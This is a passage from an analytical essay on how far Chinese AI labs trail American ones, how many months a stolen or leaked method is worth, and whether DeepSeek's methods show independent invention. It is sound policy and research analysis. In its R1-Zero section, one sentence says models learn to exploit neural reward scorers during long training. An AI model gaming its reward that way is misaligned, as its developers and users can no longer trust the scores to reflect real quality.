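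*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers did not estimate the gap in months, but the strongest Chinese open model was still far behind on hacking three months after Mythos Preview.

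China's price advantage depends on which American model is used for comparison. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an older American flagship of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50 at advertised prices. CAISI chose the cheapest American model of similar ability, GPT-5.4 mini, and found DeepSeek between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI's comparison is the better measure of price at equal quality, and it shows a modest Chinese advantage.

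Newer Chinese models have followed, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, previewed in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On scaling01's trend lines for individual labs, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches that level in March 2027.

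### Why measured lags mislead

Developers tune their models to public benchmarks and choose which results to publish, so their own figures can understate the gap. V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about two months on DeepSeek's figures and by eight on CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months, while CAISI put it six months behind. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 tested agent tasks or vision, and none tested cyber skills or the handling of very long documents. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12. American companies also choose flattering benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

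Tests of released models also miss the models that American labs have not yet released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 had finished training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. If the guess was right, the American lead in July was larger than public comparisons could show.

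Chinese labs also select what they release. Alibaba has offered some of its Max models only through its own service, so comparisons of open-weight models can miss them. Outsiders do not know what Chinese labs are keeping back. However, one analyst, scaling01, guesses that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true gap, since Chinese labs can release a model sooner after training it.

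Some errors make Chinese models look further behind than they are. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not adjust its setup to get their best performance. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models when testing their abilities, so its comparison measures what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

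Capability scores also don't adjust for model size. Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scaling01 estimates that it is larger than some of the American models it beats. A lab with enough chips can make up for weaker methods by training a bigger model. So a short lag in capability could hide a longer lag in methods, and the lag in methods is the one that matters for the value of secrets.

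Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind the US, yet many people in Washington still describe it as catching up or winning.

### What a steady lag says about secrecy

The recent changes in the lag are too small to show whether China is catching up or falling back, because the matching rule alone can produce differences of that size. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between two Chinese models, and UK AISI's cyber range moved down by two or three months. Epoch AI's open-weight lag rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

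Both explanations of China's progress, leaked methods and independent research, predict a roughly steady lag of several months. If methods leak, the lag equals the time a method takes to reach China plus the time needed to train a model with it. Epoch AI puts the training time at perhaps three months, so a seven-month lag would leave four months for the leak. If Chinese labs work the methods out themselves, those four months are research time instead. In both cases the lag stays constant as long as these times do.

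A constant ratio of compute would also produce a steady lag, even if no methods passed between the two countries. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, which grows by a factor *g* each year in both countries, and American labs always have *R* times as much. The lag in years is then ln *R* / ln *g*. Effective compute has grown roughly fifteenfold a year, so a fivefold American advantage would produce a lag of seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average, and a tenfold advantage would produce a lag of ten months.

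The formula also helps to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast. A hundredfold American lead in effective compute would put China about 20 months behind, longer than any of the general measures shows. Even the 14-month lag for GPT-4 would imply a lead of only about 24-fold. These lags are evidence against a large American lead now, though leaks may be why the lead is small.

If leaks gave Chinese labs every important method as soon as American labs had it, and methods were all that mattered, Chinese labs should trail by little more than the three months it takes to train a model. Most general measures of the lag are longer than that, so either the leaks are slow or partial, or Chinese labs lack something else, such as chips.

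Comparing the compute used to train equally capable models reveals more about methods than comparing their release dates. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, which CAISI considers equally capable, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, DeepSeek used roughly a seventh of the compute, eight months later. If training efficiency triples each year, eight months of progress would explain only a twofold reduction. At the tenfold yearly rate Anson Ho now favours, it would explain a nearly fivefold one. The rest could come from DeepSeek's own methods, leaked methods, training on American models' outputs, or error in the estimates, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

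## How many months a secret is worth

Leaks and independent research can both produce a steady lag, so the size of the lag cannot show what secrecy is worth. A better measure is the extra time a rival needs when it has to work without the secret. The formula below is an illustration of that idea, not an established result:

V = h + r − i

- *V* is the value of keeping the secret, in months of delay to the rival.
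- *h* is the time from the discovery of a method inside a lab to the public release of a product that uses it.
- *r* is the time from that release until a rival has independently built a working model of the same kind.
- *i* is the time a rival needs to put the secret to use once it has it, including a training run.

Without a leak, the rival has its own version *h* + *r* months after the discovery. If the secret leaks on the day of discovery, the rival needs *i* months. If *h* is 4, *r* is 4 and *i* is 3, secrecy delays the rival by 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 months. If *i* is longer than *h* + *r*, secrecy does not delay the rival.

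| Case | *h* | *r* | *i* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 months |
| The lab releases a product at once | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 month |
| The lab keeps the method in-house for a year | 12 | 4 | 3 | 13 months |
| Rivals need a year to reproduce it | 4 | 12 | 3 | 13 months |
| A thief needs seven months to make it work | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 month |

A secret also loses a month of value for each month that passes before it leaks. In the starting example, a spy who gets the method on release day saves the rival one month, while a spy who gets it five months after the discovery saves it no time.

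Both *r* and *i* include a training run, so a longer run adds the same amount to each and leaves *V* unchanged. *V* depends only on how long the lab holds the method before release, how long rivals take to rediscover it, and how long a thief takes to understand it. In the starting example, four of the five months come from the period before release. If rediscovery is quick, most of the benefit of security comes from protecting unreleased work.

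That period can be long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 218 days for GPT-4, counting from the end of training. The paper also estimates about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. A lab settles on its methods before it trains the model, so the true *h* is longer in both cases.

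### How quickly rivals reproduced o1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put an early version of its reasoning model online in November, Google released a reasoning version of Gemini in December, and DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025. That makes *r* about four months for R1, or less if the November preview counts. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method internally within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

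The method therefore reached DeepSeek about as fast as it reached Google, so espionage isn't needed to explain the speed, though it could still have contributed. Aschenbrenner had pointed to reinforcement learning in *Lock down the labs* three months before o1, so the general direction was already public and OpenAI had only the recipe left to keep secret.

R1 scored 12 points lower than o1 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. If replication requires a full match, *r* was 8.5 months. But DeepSeek needed the last four and a half months even though it knew its own recipe completely, and a thief with OpenAI's recipe might have needed similar time for refinement. If so, requiring a full match adds the same amount of time to *r* and *i*, and *V* stays at about five months.

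The same authors compared how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of three periods:

| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

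They conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. Some followers may also have trained on the leaders' outputs, which would shorten the time without any rediscovery. The table still gives a reasonable range for *r* in recent years, about four to nine months.

### How academics nearly matched AlphaFold 2

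AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner test of how much outsiders can do with an outline. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that are not yet public. The company described five features of the design but did not publish the method. These included using attention in place of an older technique and training the whole network together, from a protein's sequence to its three-dimensional shape.

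Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, describe how they worked from that outline at the University of Washington. They tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. A version with two tracks, one for the protein's sequence and one for the distances between its parts, beat their earlier system. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 did not have in that form, improved the results further. They called the system RoseTTAFold, posted a preprint in June 2021 and published the paper in July, on the same day as DeepMind's.

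RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI, reading the scores off the published chart, puts RoseTTAFold at about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes fit the real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. It estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. Baek and colleagues, the academics who built RoseTTAFold, suggest that hardware limits may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

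The case supports an *r* of about seven months, but only for getting close, and only with five substantial hints. David Baker, who ran the laboratory, told *Science* that "our work is really based on their advances," as GeekWire reported. A lab that released a product without describing its design would give rivals less to start from.

### The four-minute mile effect

The phrase comes from running. Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Landy had come within about two seconds of four minutes before Bannister's run, but popular accounts say that run removed a psychological barrier. In AI, the effect depends more on how a lab allocates its researchers and chips than on belief.

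Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas for improving its models, each needing a month of experiments, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it finds the right one after 5.5 months on average. If a competitor then releases a product that rules out all but two, the average search falls to 1.5 months. The lab saves four months even though nobody leaked a method. Without the competitor's success, the lab might also have given up after three or four failures, or never started.

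OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gave rivals this kind of help. It disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in steps before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. Rivals could also see how large the gain was, because o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad and the older GPT-4o solved 12%. The announcement included several examples of the model's hidden reasoning but did not explain how OpenAI chose the training problems or scored the answers.

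This effect limits what lab security can achieve, because any product shows what its lab has achieved. A lab could delay the hint by keeping its best model in-house, which would raise *h* but lose sales. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expresses doubt that governments could restrict algorithmic ideas for long, partly because researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information.

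### One theft compared with a steady leak

A single theft gives a rival a temporary gain. Suppose, using the numbers above, that a Chinese lab without leaks always works with methods that American labs discovered eight months earlier (*h* + *r*). One day a spy copies everything the leading American lab knows, and then loses access. After three months of training, the Chinese lab has a model built on three-month-old methods. The stolen methods keep aging, and eight months after the theft the lab's own rediscoveries catch up with them.

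| Months after the first leak | Lag with no leak | Lag after a single theft | Lag with a continuous leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

These lags are measured against the American lab's internal research, not its released products. The single theft helps for five months, with the benefit shrinking steadily to zero, while a continuous leak helps for as long as it lasts. Dean therefore defines security by how well a lab protects each month's new information.

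In this example, a complete and continuous leak would also let the Chinese lab finish its model a month before the American lab released its own. Nothing like that has happened at the frontier, so any real leak has helped Chinese labs less than this one would.

What staff know when they change jobs goes out of date, as do the secrets taken in the single theft. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Alessio Fanelli pointed out that Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet by his account their Claude models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and not GPT-4. He also said that someone who stole GPT-4's weights would be about two years behind by the time the model was running, because it was already old. Gossip between labs, which Shawn Wang described in the same conversation, spreads methods more steadily.

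### Why the values do not add up

If one secret is worth five months, ten are worth less than fifty, because a rival can work on several problems at once and use all the solutions in a single training run. Suppose an American lab discovers two methods on the same day and releases them together, and a rival would need one month to rediscover each. If the rival has two teams, keeping both methods secret delays it by five months, the same as keeping one secret. If one team has to solve them in turn, the delay is six months. If either method would be enough for the result the rival wants, it needs to find only the easier one.

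A rival can also make up for a missing method with more compute, which sets another limit on how much time a secret is worth. That limit in years is ln *R* / ln *g*, the same formula that turned a compute ratio into a lag, where *R* is now the efficiency gain from the secret and *g* is the yearly growth in the rival's effective compute. A method that doubles efficiency is worth at most about three months if the rival's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and at most about five months if it grows fivefold.

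Efficiency gains multiply when the methods fix different problems, so a lab with three independent secrets, each worth a doubling, has an eightfold advantage. At fifteenfold annual growth, a rival would need about nine months to close that gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability, which would be worth about 18 months at the same growth rate. But 61-fold is the widest difference between developers, not the typical American lead over China, and some of it may come from data or skills that a thief could not copy. The paper also finds that added compute drives most progress at the frontier, and that private methods matter most for making smaller, cheaper models.

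### When a secret could be worth years

The estimates that a secret lasts months assume that rivals see a product, guess roughly how it works and have the resources to test their guess. A secret could last much longer if one of these conditions fails.

A lab might find a training method that leaves no visible trace in its products. Users would notice a better model, but competitors would probably credit it to more chips or better data and not look for the method, so *r* could run for years. The limit from extra compute would still apply if the method only saved compute, but not if it produced an ability that no affordable amount of compute could otherwise produce, which is the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind.

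A rival may also lack the compute to rediscover a method quickly. If finding it takes 10²⁶ operations of experiments and the rival can spare 10²⁵ a month, the search takes ten months even if the rival knows exactly what to look for. A leak would let the rival skip most of those experiments, so the same secret is worth more against a rival that is short of chips.

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a valuable secret. The historian David Holloway, cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. They knew a bomb would work, and the American government had published a general account of the project in August 1945. The details from spies apparently still saved years, because producing the material and designing the weapon took an enormous industrial effort.

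Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the stolen data saved any time. Soviet scientists checked it laboriously, partly because the Americans could have planted false information, and that checking belongs in *i*. Holloway's view is more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But Gordin is right that a thief has to check what it has stolen before relying on it, and an AI lab would have to run its own experiments to do that.

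Chinese labs took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, the slowest well-measured catch-up in AI. With *h* at seven months and *i* at three, the formula gives a value of 18 months. That overstates the value of any one secret, because GPT-4 also depended on large numbers of chips and on engineers who could keep them running. A Chinese lab with the full recipe in 2022 might have needed a year to use it, which would cut the value to nine months.

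Claude Mythos Preview may become another slow case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and in July ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* still described the first comparable Chinese model as coming "soon". Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang had predicted one before the end of the year, which would put *r* under nine months. Outsiders do not know how much of Mythos's ability comes from secret methods rather than scale, so even a long delay would not show what its secrets are worth.

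### How AI-run research could change the value

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which could lengthen or shorten leads. A lab with better models can use them to find new methods, then use those methods to build still better models. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered these gains noticeable but not decisive, and expected they could widen the gap between labs even if the gap in compute stayed the same. But AI systems could also make rediscovery easier, because a follower could have thousands of them test candidate methods.

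*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo corrects his earlier argument, helps separate the two effects. In his model, each lab discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has. If nobody shares anything, the leader's lead in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays fixed. He compares the labs to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks sharply.

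The same distinction applies to *V*. Suppose AI makes research three times faster for both sides. In the starting example, rediscovery takes ten days instead of a month, and the value of the secret falls from 5 months to about 4.3. But each month now brings three times as much progress, so the delay is equivalent to 13 months at the old pace. If only the American lab speeds up, the delay stays at 5 months, equivalent to 15 at the old pace. AI-run research can therefore shorten a lead in calendar time while increasing the gap in capability.

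The effect on *h* could be greater than either. A lab that sells its best research models gives its rivals better tools for rediscovering its methods. Keeping the models in-house for a year gives up revenue but extends the value of every method they find by months, provided nothing leaks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that such hoarding could slow followers substantially, but argues that they would still catch up in the long run if some progress remains shared.

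## DeepSeek's methods as evidence of independent invention

Secrecy protects an American lab's lead for only a few months if Chinese labs can find new methods on their own. DeepSeek is the best test of this because it publishes so much. Since early 2024, it has issued detailed technical reports on its main models, with equations, settings and some of the experiments behind its choices. Outsiders can therefore usually tell when DeepSeek published a method, but not whether a more secretive American lab was already using it.

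### Four meanings of independence

A lab can develop a method independently in four senses, and arguments over whether DeepSeek innovates or copies often mix them up.

- Conceiving an idea first. Nobody else had the idea, so nobody could have leaked it.
- Rediscovering an idea. Another lab found the method and kept it secret, and the follower worked it out again. A leak would produce the same outcome, so only evidence about how the follower got there can separate the two.
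- Engineering a known idea better. The idea is already public, so the lab needs no spy to learn of it, and the improvements may be its own.
- Making an idea work at scale. Methods that succeed in small experiments often fail in very large training runs. Labs learn to fix this through practice, though new staff can also bring the know-how from elsewhere.

### Multi-head latent attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, a model stores numbers for each earlier token in a key-value cache. A model has many attention heads, which each compare tokens in a different way, and in the standard design each head stores its own set of numbers. In long documents the cache fills the chip's memory. Google's Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set, and Google researchers proposed in 2023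 that each group of heads share a set. Both designs save memory but give the heads less information to work with.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. The model compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, caches it with a small separate part that holds the token's position, and expands the vector for each head when needed. In V3's published settings, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, about 72% fewer than the 2,048 in a common grouped-query attention design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the resulting performance as comparable to that of plain attention.

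Compressing data through a narrow layer is an old technique, but DeepSeek appears to have been the first to publish this use of it, and Epoch AI counts MLA among the company's own innovations. Others have since adopted it. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), for example, presents a way to convert models built without MLA to use it. Nobody outside the leading American labs knows whether those labs use MLA.

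### The mixture-of-experts design

Larger models tend to be better, but each parameter used on a token takes compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion, about 5.5%, on each token. Google researchers published the approach for language in 2017 and scaled it up by 2021. GPT-4 was also publicly rumoured to work this way. According to Schneider and Hauser, the programmer George Hotz had described GPT-4's expert design on Fanelli and Wang's podcast.

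DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design is better engineering of a known American idea. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts than Google had, and added some that process every token. It also changed how the router spreads the work. If the router favours a few experts, the chips holding them become overloaded while others wait. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts. DeepSeek reports better performance than with penalties alone, though it keeps a tiny penalty to prevent extreme imbalances.

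V3 also learns to predict more than one token ahead. DeepSeek credits this idea to a 2024 paper whose lead author worked at Meta. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's test of the method left out the extra training time it takes.

### Training on restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. V3's experts are spread over many servers, so tokens have to travel between servers. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

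The links inside a server carry 160 gigabytes a second, 3.2 times as much as the links between servers, which carry 50. DeepSeek therefore sends each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow link once per server, and the fast links then pass it to the right chips. This lets a token reach an average of 3.2 experts per server, or about 13 in all, without adding communication time, and V3 uses only eight.

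DeepSeek also developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of data while sending another. It builds on published scheduling methods and feeds data through the model from both ends at once. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to manage the traffic and programmed them with low-level instructions. For V4, they split the experts into waves so that computing can start before all the data has arrived. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use of the model, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

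DeepSeek also trained with 8-bit numbers, where labs usually use 16-bit ones. The smaller format halves memory use and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can ruin the result. One very large value in a table forces the computer to rescale the whole table, and the small values lose precision. DeepSeek rescales in small groups, so an extreme value affects only the values in its group. It found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of accuracy when it adds up long lists of products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. Its engineers fixed this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 items. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the model's training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

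Nvidia and others had already published work on 8-bit training. DeepSeek's independent contribution was to scale a known method, and it claims to be the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. Its routing for the H800 is more distinctive, because American labs could buy faster chips and had little reason to design around slow links.

### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the training program has to determine whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. For language models this network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually comes only at the end of an answer.

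DeepSeek proposed a simpler algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published that February. The model answers the same question several times, and the program scores each answer against the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the reward for one answer and *A* is how strongly training should encourage it. Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. *A* is then +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, and calculating it doesn't require a second network.

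GRPO raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later compared GRPO with PPO. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore saves compute and effort, but it doesn't give a model abilities that PPO could not. Researchers had already used the average of several samples as a baseline in other kinds of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek contributed a version that suited language models.

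GRPO has spread widely. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites several variants, including group sequence policy optimization from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek still uses GRPO in V4.

### R1-Zero

Labs usually teach a model to reason by first showing it worked solutions written by people. These are expensive, and they may limit the model to human ways of solving problems. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step. It took V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a required format. It avoided using another neural network to score the answers, because models learn to exploit such scoring during long training.

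Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, so R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the mathematics exam where o1 had scored 74%, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work without being shown examples. The answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added curated examples and further training stages to produce R1.

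R1-Zero came after o1, and OpenAI had already announced that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, so DeepSeek did not conceive the approach first. It may have rediscovered the method, and its earlier papers make this plausible. DeepSeek had developed the GRPO algorithm seven months before o1 appeared. In *DeepSeekMath* it also tried rewarding each step of a solution as well as the final answer, whereas R1-Zero's accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. This change suggests that DeepSeek was learning from its own experiments.

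But a lab with OpenAI's recipe could also have run it with GRPO. OpenAI has never published the recipe, so outsiders cannot check whether DeepSeek's shares any arbitrary settings with it. The company's separate claim that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models is mostly about data, not algorithm design.

### Sparse attention

DeepSeek has also published several efficient attention methods. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a method that uses a low-compute first pass to score the relevance of each earlier token, then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring ones. If the model selects 2,000 tokens from a 100,000-token document, full attention covers 2% of the text. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that the computation in the first pass still grows with the square of the text's length, but is modest because the pass uses much shorter vectors.

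In some layers, V4 also compresses each run of neighbouring tokens into a single entry before making the selection. Other layers compress far more heavily and skip the selection. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. The reduction is smaller for short texts.

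The general idea was already public. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists earlier designs, including OpenAI's Sparse Transformer from 2019 and Google's Routing Transformer. DeepSeek contributed a version that works in a very large model and runs fast on real chips. Other Chinese labs have followed with their own designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), from the food-delivery company Meituan, both cite DeepSeek's work.

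### What V3 cost

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main stage of V3's training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated that its reported cost total covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the cost of training one of DeepSeek's own R1-series models, which V3 learned from during post-training.

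Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of catching up with OpenAI, and investors sold Nvidia shares heavily in January 2025. Dario Amodei replied that month that American labs had not spent billions on a comparable model, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. Both figures are consistent with DeepSeek's, because the three measure different things. Epoch AI also thinks that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated, though it estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

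DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours is believable. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so this run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit numbers. That efficiency is ordinary, so the figure gives no reason to suspect that DeepSeek hid chips used for this run.

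V3's training cost is also close to what would be expected from general progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate of $80 million to $100 million for it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen about 13-fold by December 2024, to between $6 million and $8 million. V3 is better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but cheaper computing explains part of the saving. The founder of 01.AI, another Chinese company, claimed in late 2024 that its Yi-Lightning model cost $3 million to train, though few details of the model are public.

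A lab could have reached V3's low cost by keeping up with published research and implementing it well, so the cost is equally weak evidence of stolen methods and of exceptional invention.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot's best-known contribution concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published an optimiser called Muon, which reshapes each update so that a few dominant directions do not crowd out the rest. Moonshot adapted it for large language models and reported in early 2025 that it needed about half the compute of the standard optimiser. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4, following Moonshot on several details and changing others. Both Chinese labs got the idea from public work.

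Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. Its researchers had also found that they could do without a second network to estimate rewards and without rewarding each step. Two labs reaching similar conclusions at the same time suggests that the recipe was not hard to find after o1. But the labs may also have learned from each other or from a common source.

DeepSeek borrows from other Chinese labs too. ByteDance researchers had proposed replacing the single path that carries information from layer to layer with several parallel paths that the model can mix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For V4, it required the mixing weights to be non-negative and sum to one in every row and column, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal.

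Alibaba's example is gated attention. In plain attention, each head's weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant tends to put its weight on the first token of the text. Alibaba's Qwen team added a gate that can turn a head's output down towards zero. According to *Gated Sparse Attention*, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5% and allowed faster training without instability. Alibaba built it into its Qwen3-Next model. DeepSeek's V4 addresses the same problem with an extra learned term that lets the weights add up to less than one, and DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication as one source. If Alibaba had copied a hidden American method, the two companies' solutions would probably look more alike.

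Chinese labs are not fully independent of one another, though. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports an unverified claim by someone at a frontier lab that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 build on DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2. If this is true, any method DeepSeek used, even a stolen one, would soon reach Moonshot and Zhipu through DeepSeek's open releases. AI Proem also points to signs of original work at both labs, such as Moonshot's large-scale production of synthetic training data and Zhipu's own reinforcement learning software.

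### Which methods a leak could explain

| Method | Main sense of independence | Could a leak explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| H800 communication tricks | Better engineering | Very unlikely, since American labs had little use for them |
| Multi-head latent attention | First to publish | Unlikely, but an American lab could have had it in private |
| GRPO | First to publish this version | Unlikely, for the same reason |
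| Mixture-of-experts changes | Better engineering | No leak needed for the idea, and the changes seem to be DeepSeek's own |
| 8-bit training | Scaling | Possible for the know-how, though the methods were mostly public |
| Sparse attention | Better engineering and scaling | Possible for details, but public designs from 2019 onwards offered a starting point |
| R1-Zero | Rediscovery | Cannot tell |

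DeepSeek may have been the first to publish an idea without being the first to have it, because an American lab may have found it earlier and kept it secret. Still, a company that stole a method has good reason not to publish it, since the lab it was stolen from might recognise it and every other competitor could use it. This argument against theft is not conclusive, because a lab that recognised its own secret might keep quiet to avoid confirming that the method works.

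The H800 work is the strongest evidence of independence, but it shows that Chinese engineers can run large training jobs well, which Aschenbrenner already grants. His premise is that Chinese labs could not soon find the key new ideas themselves. MLA and GRPO count against this premise, because DeepSeek published both before any American lab did and neither was an obvious copy. However, both make models cheaper to train or run rather than giving them a new kind of ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the largest advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

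Of the DeepSeek methods discussed here, only R1-Zero produced a large new ability, and it came after OpenAI had publicly demonstrated o1. Given its earlier work on GRPO, DeepSeek would probably have developed reasoning models eventually, but its reports cannot show how long that would have taken without o1.

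## Training on the outputs of American models

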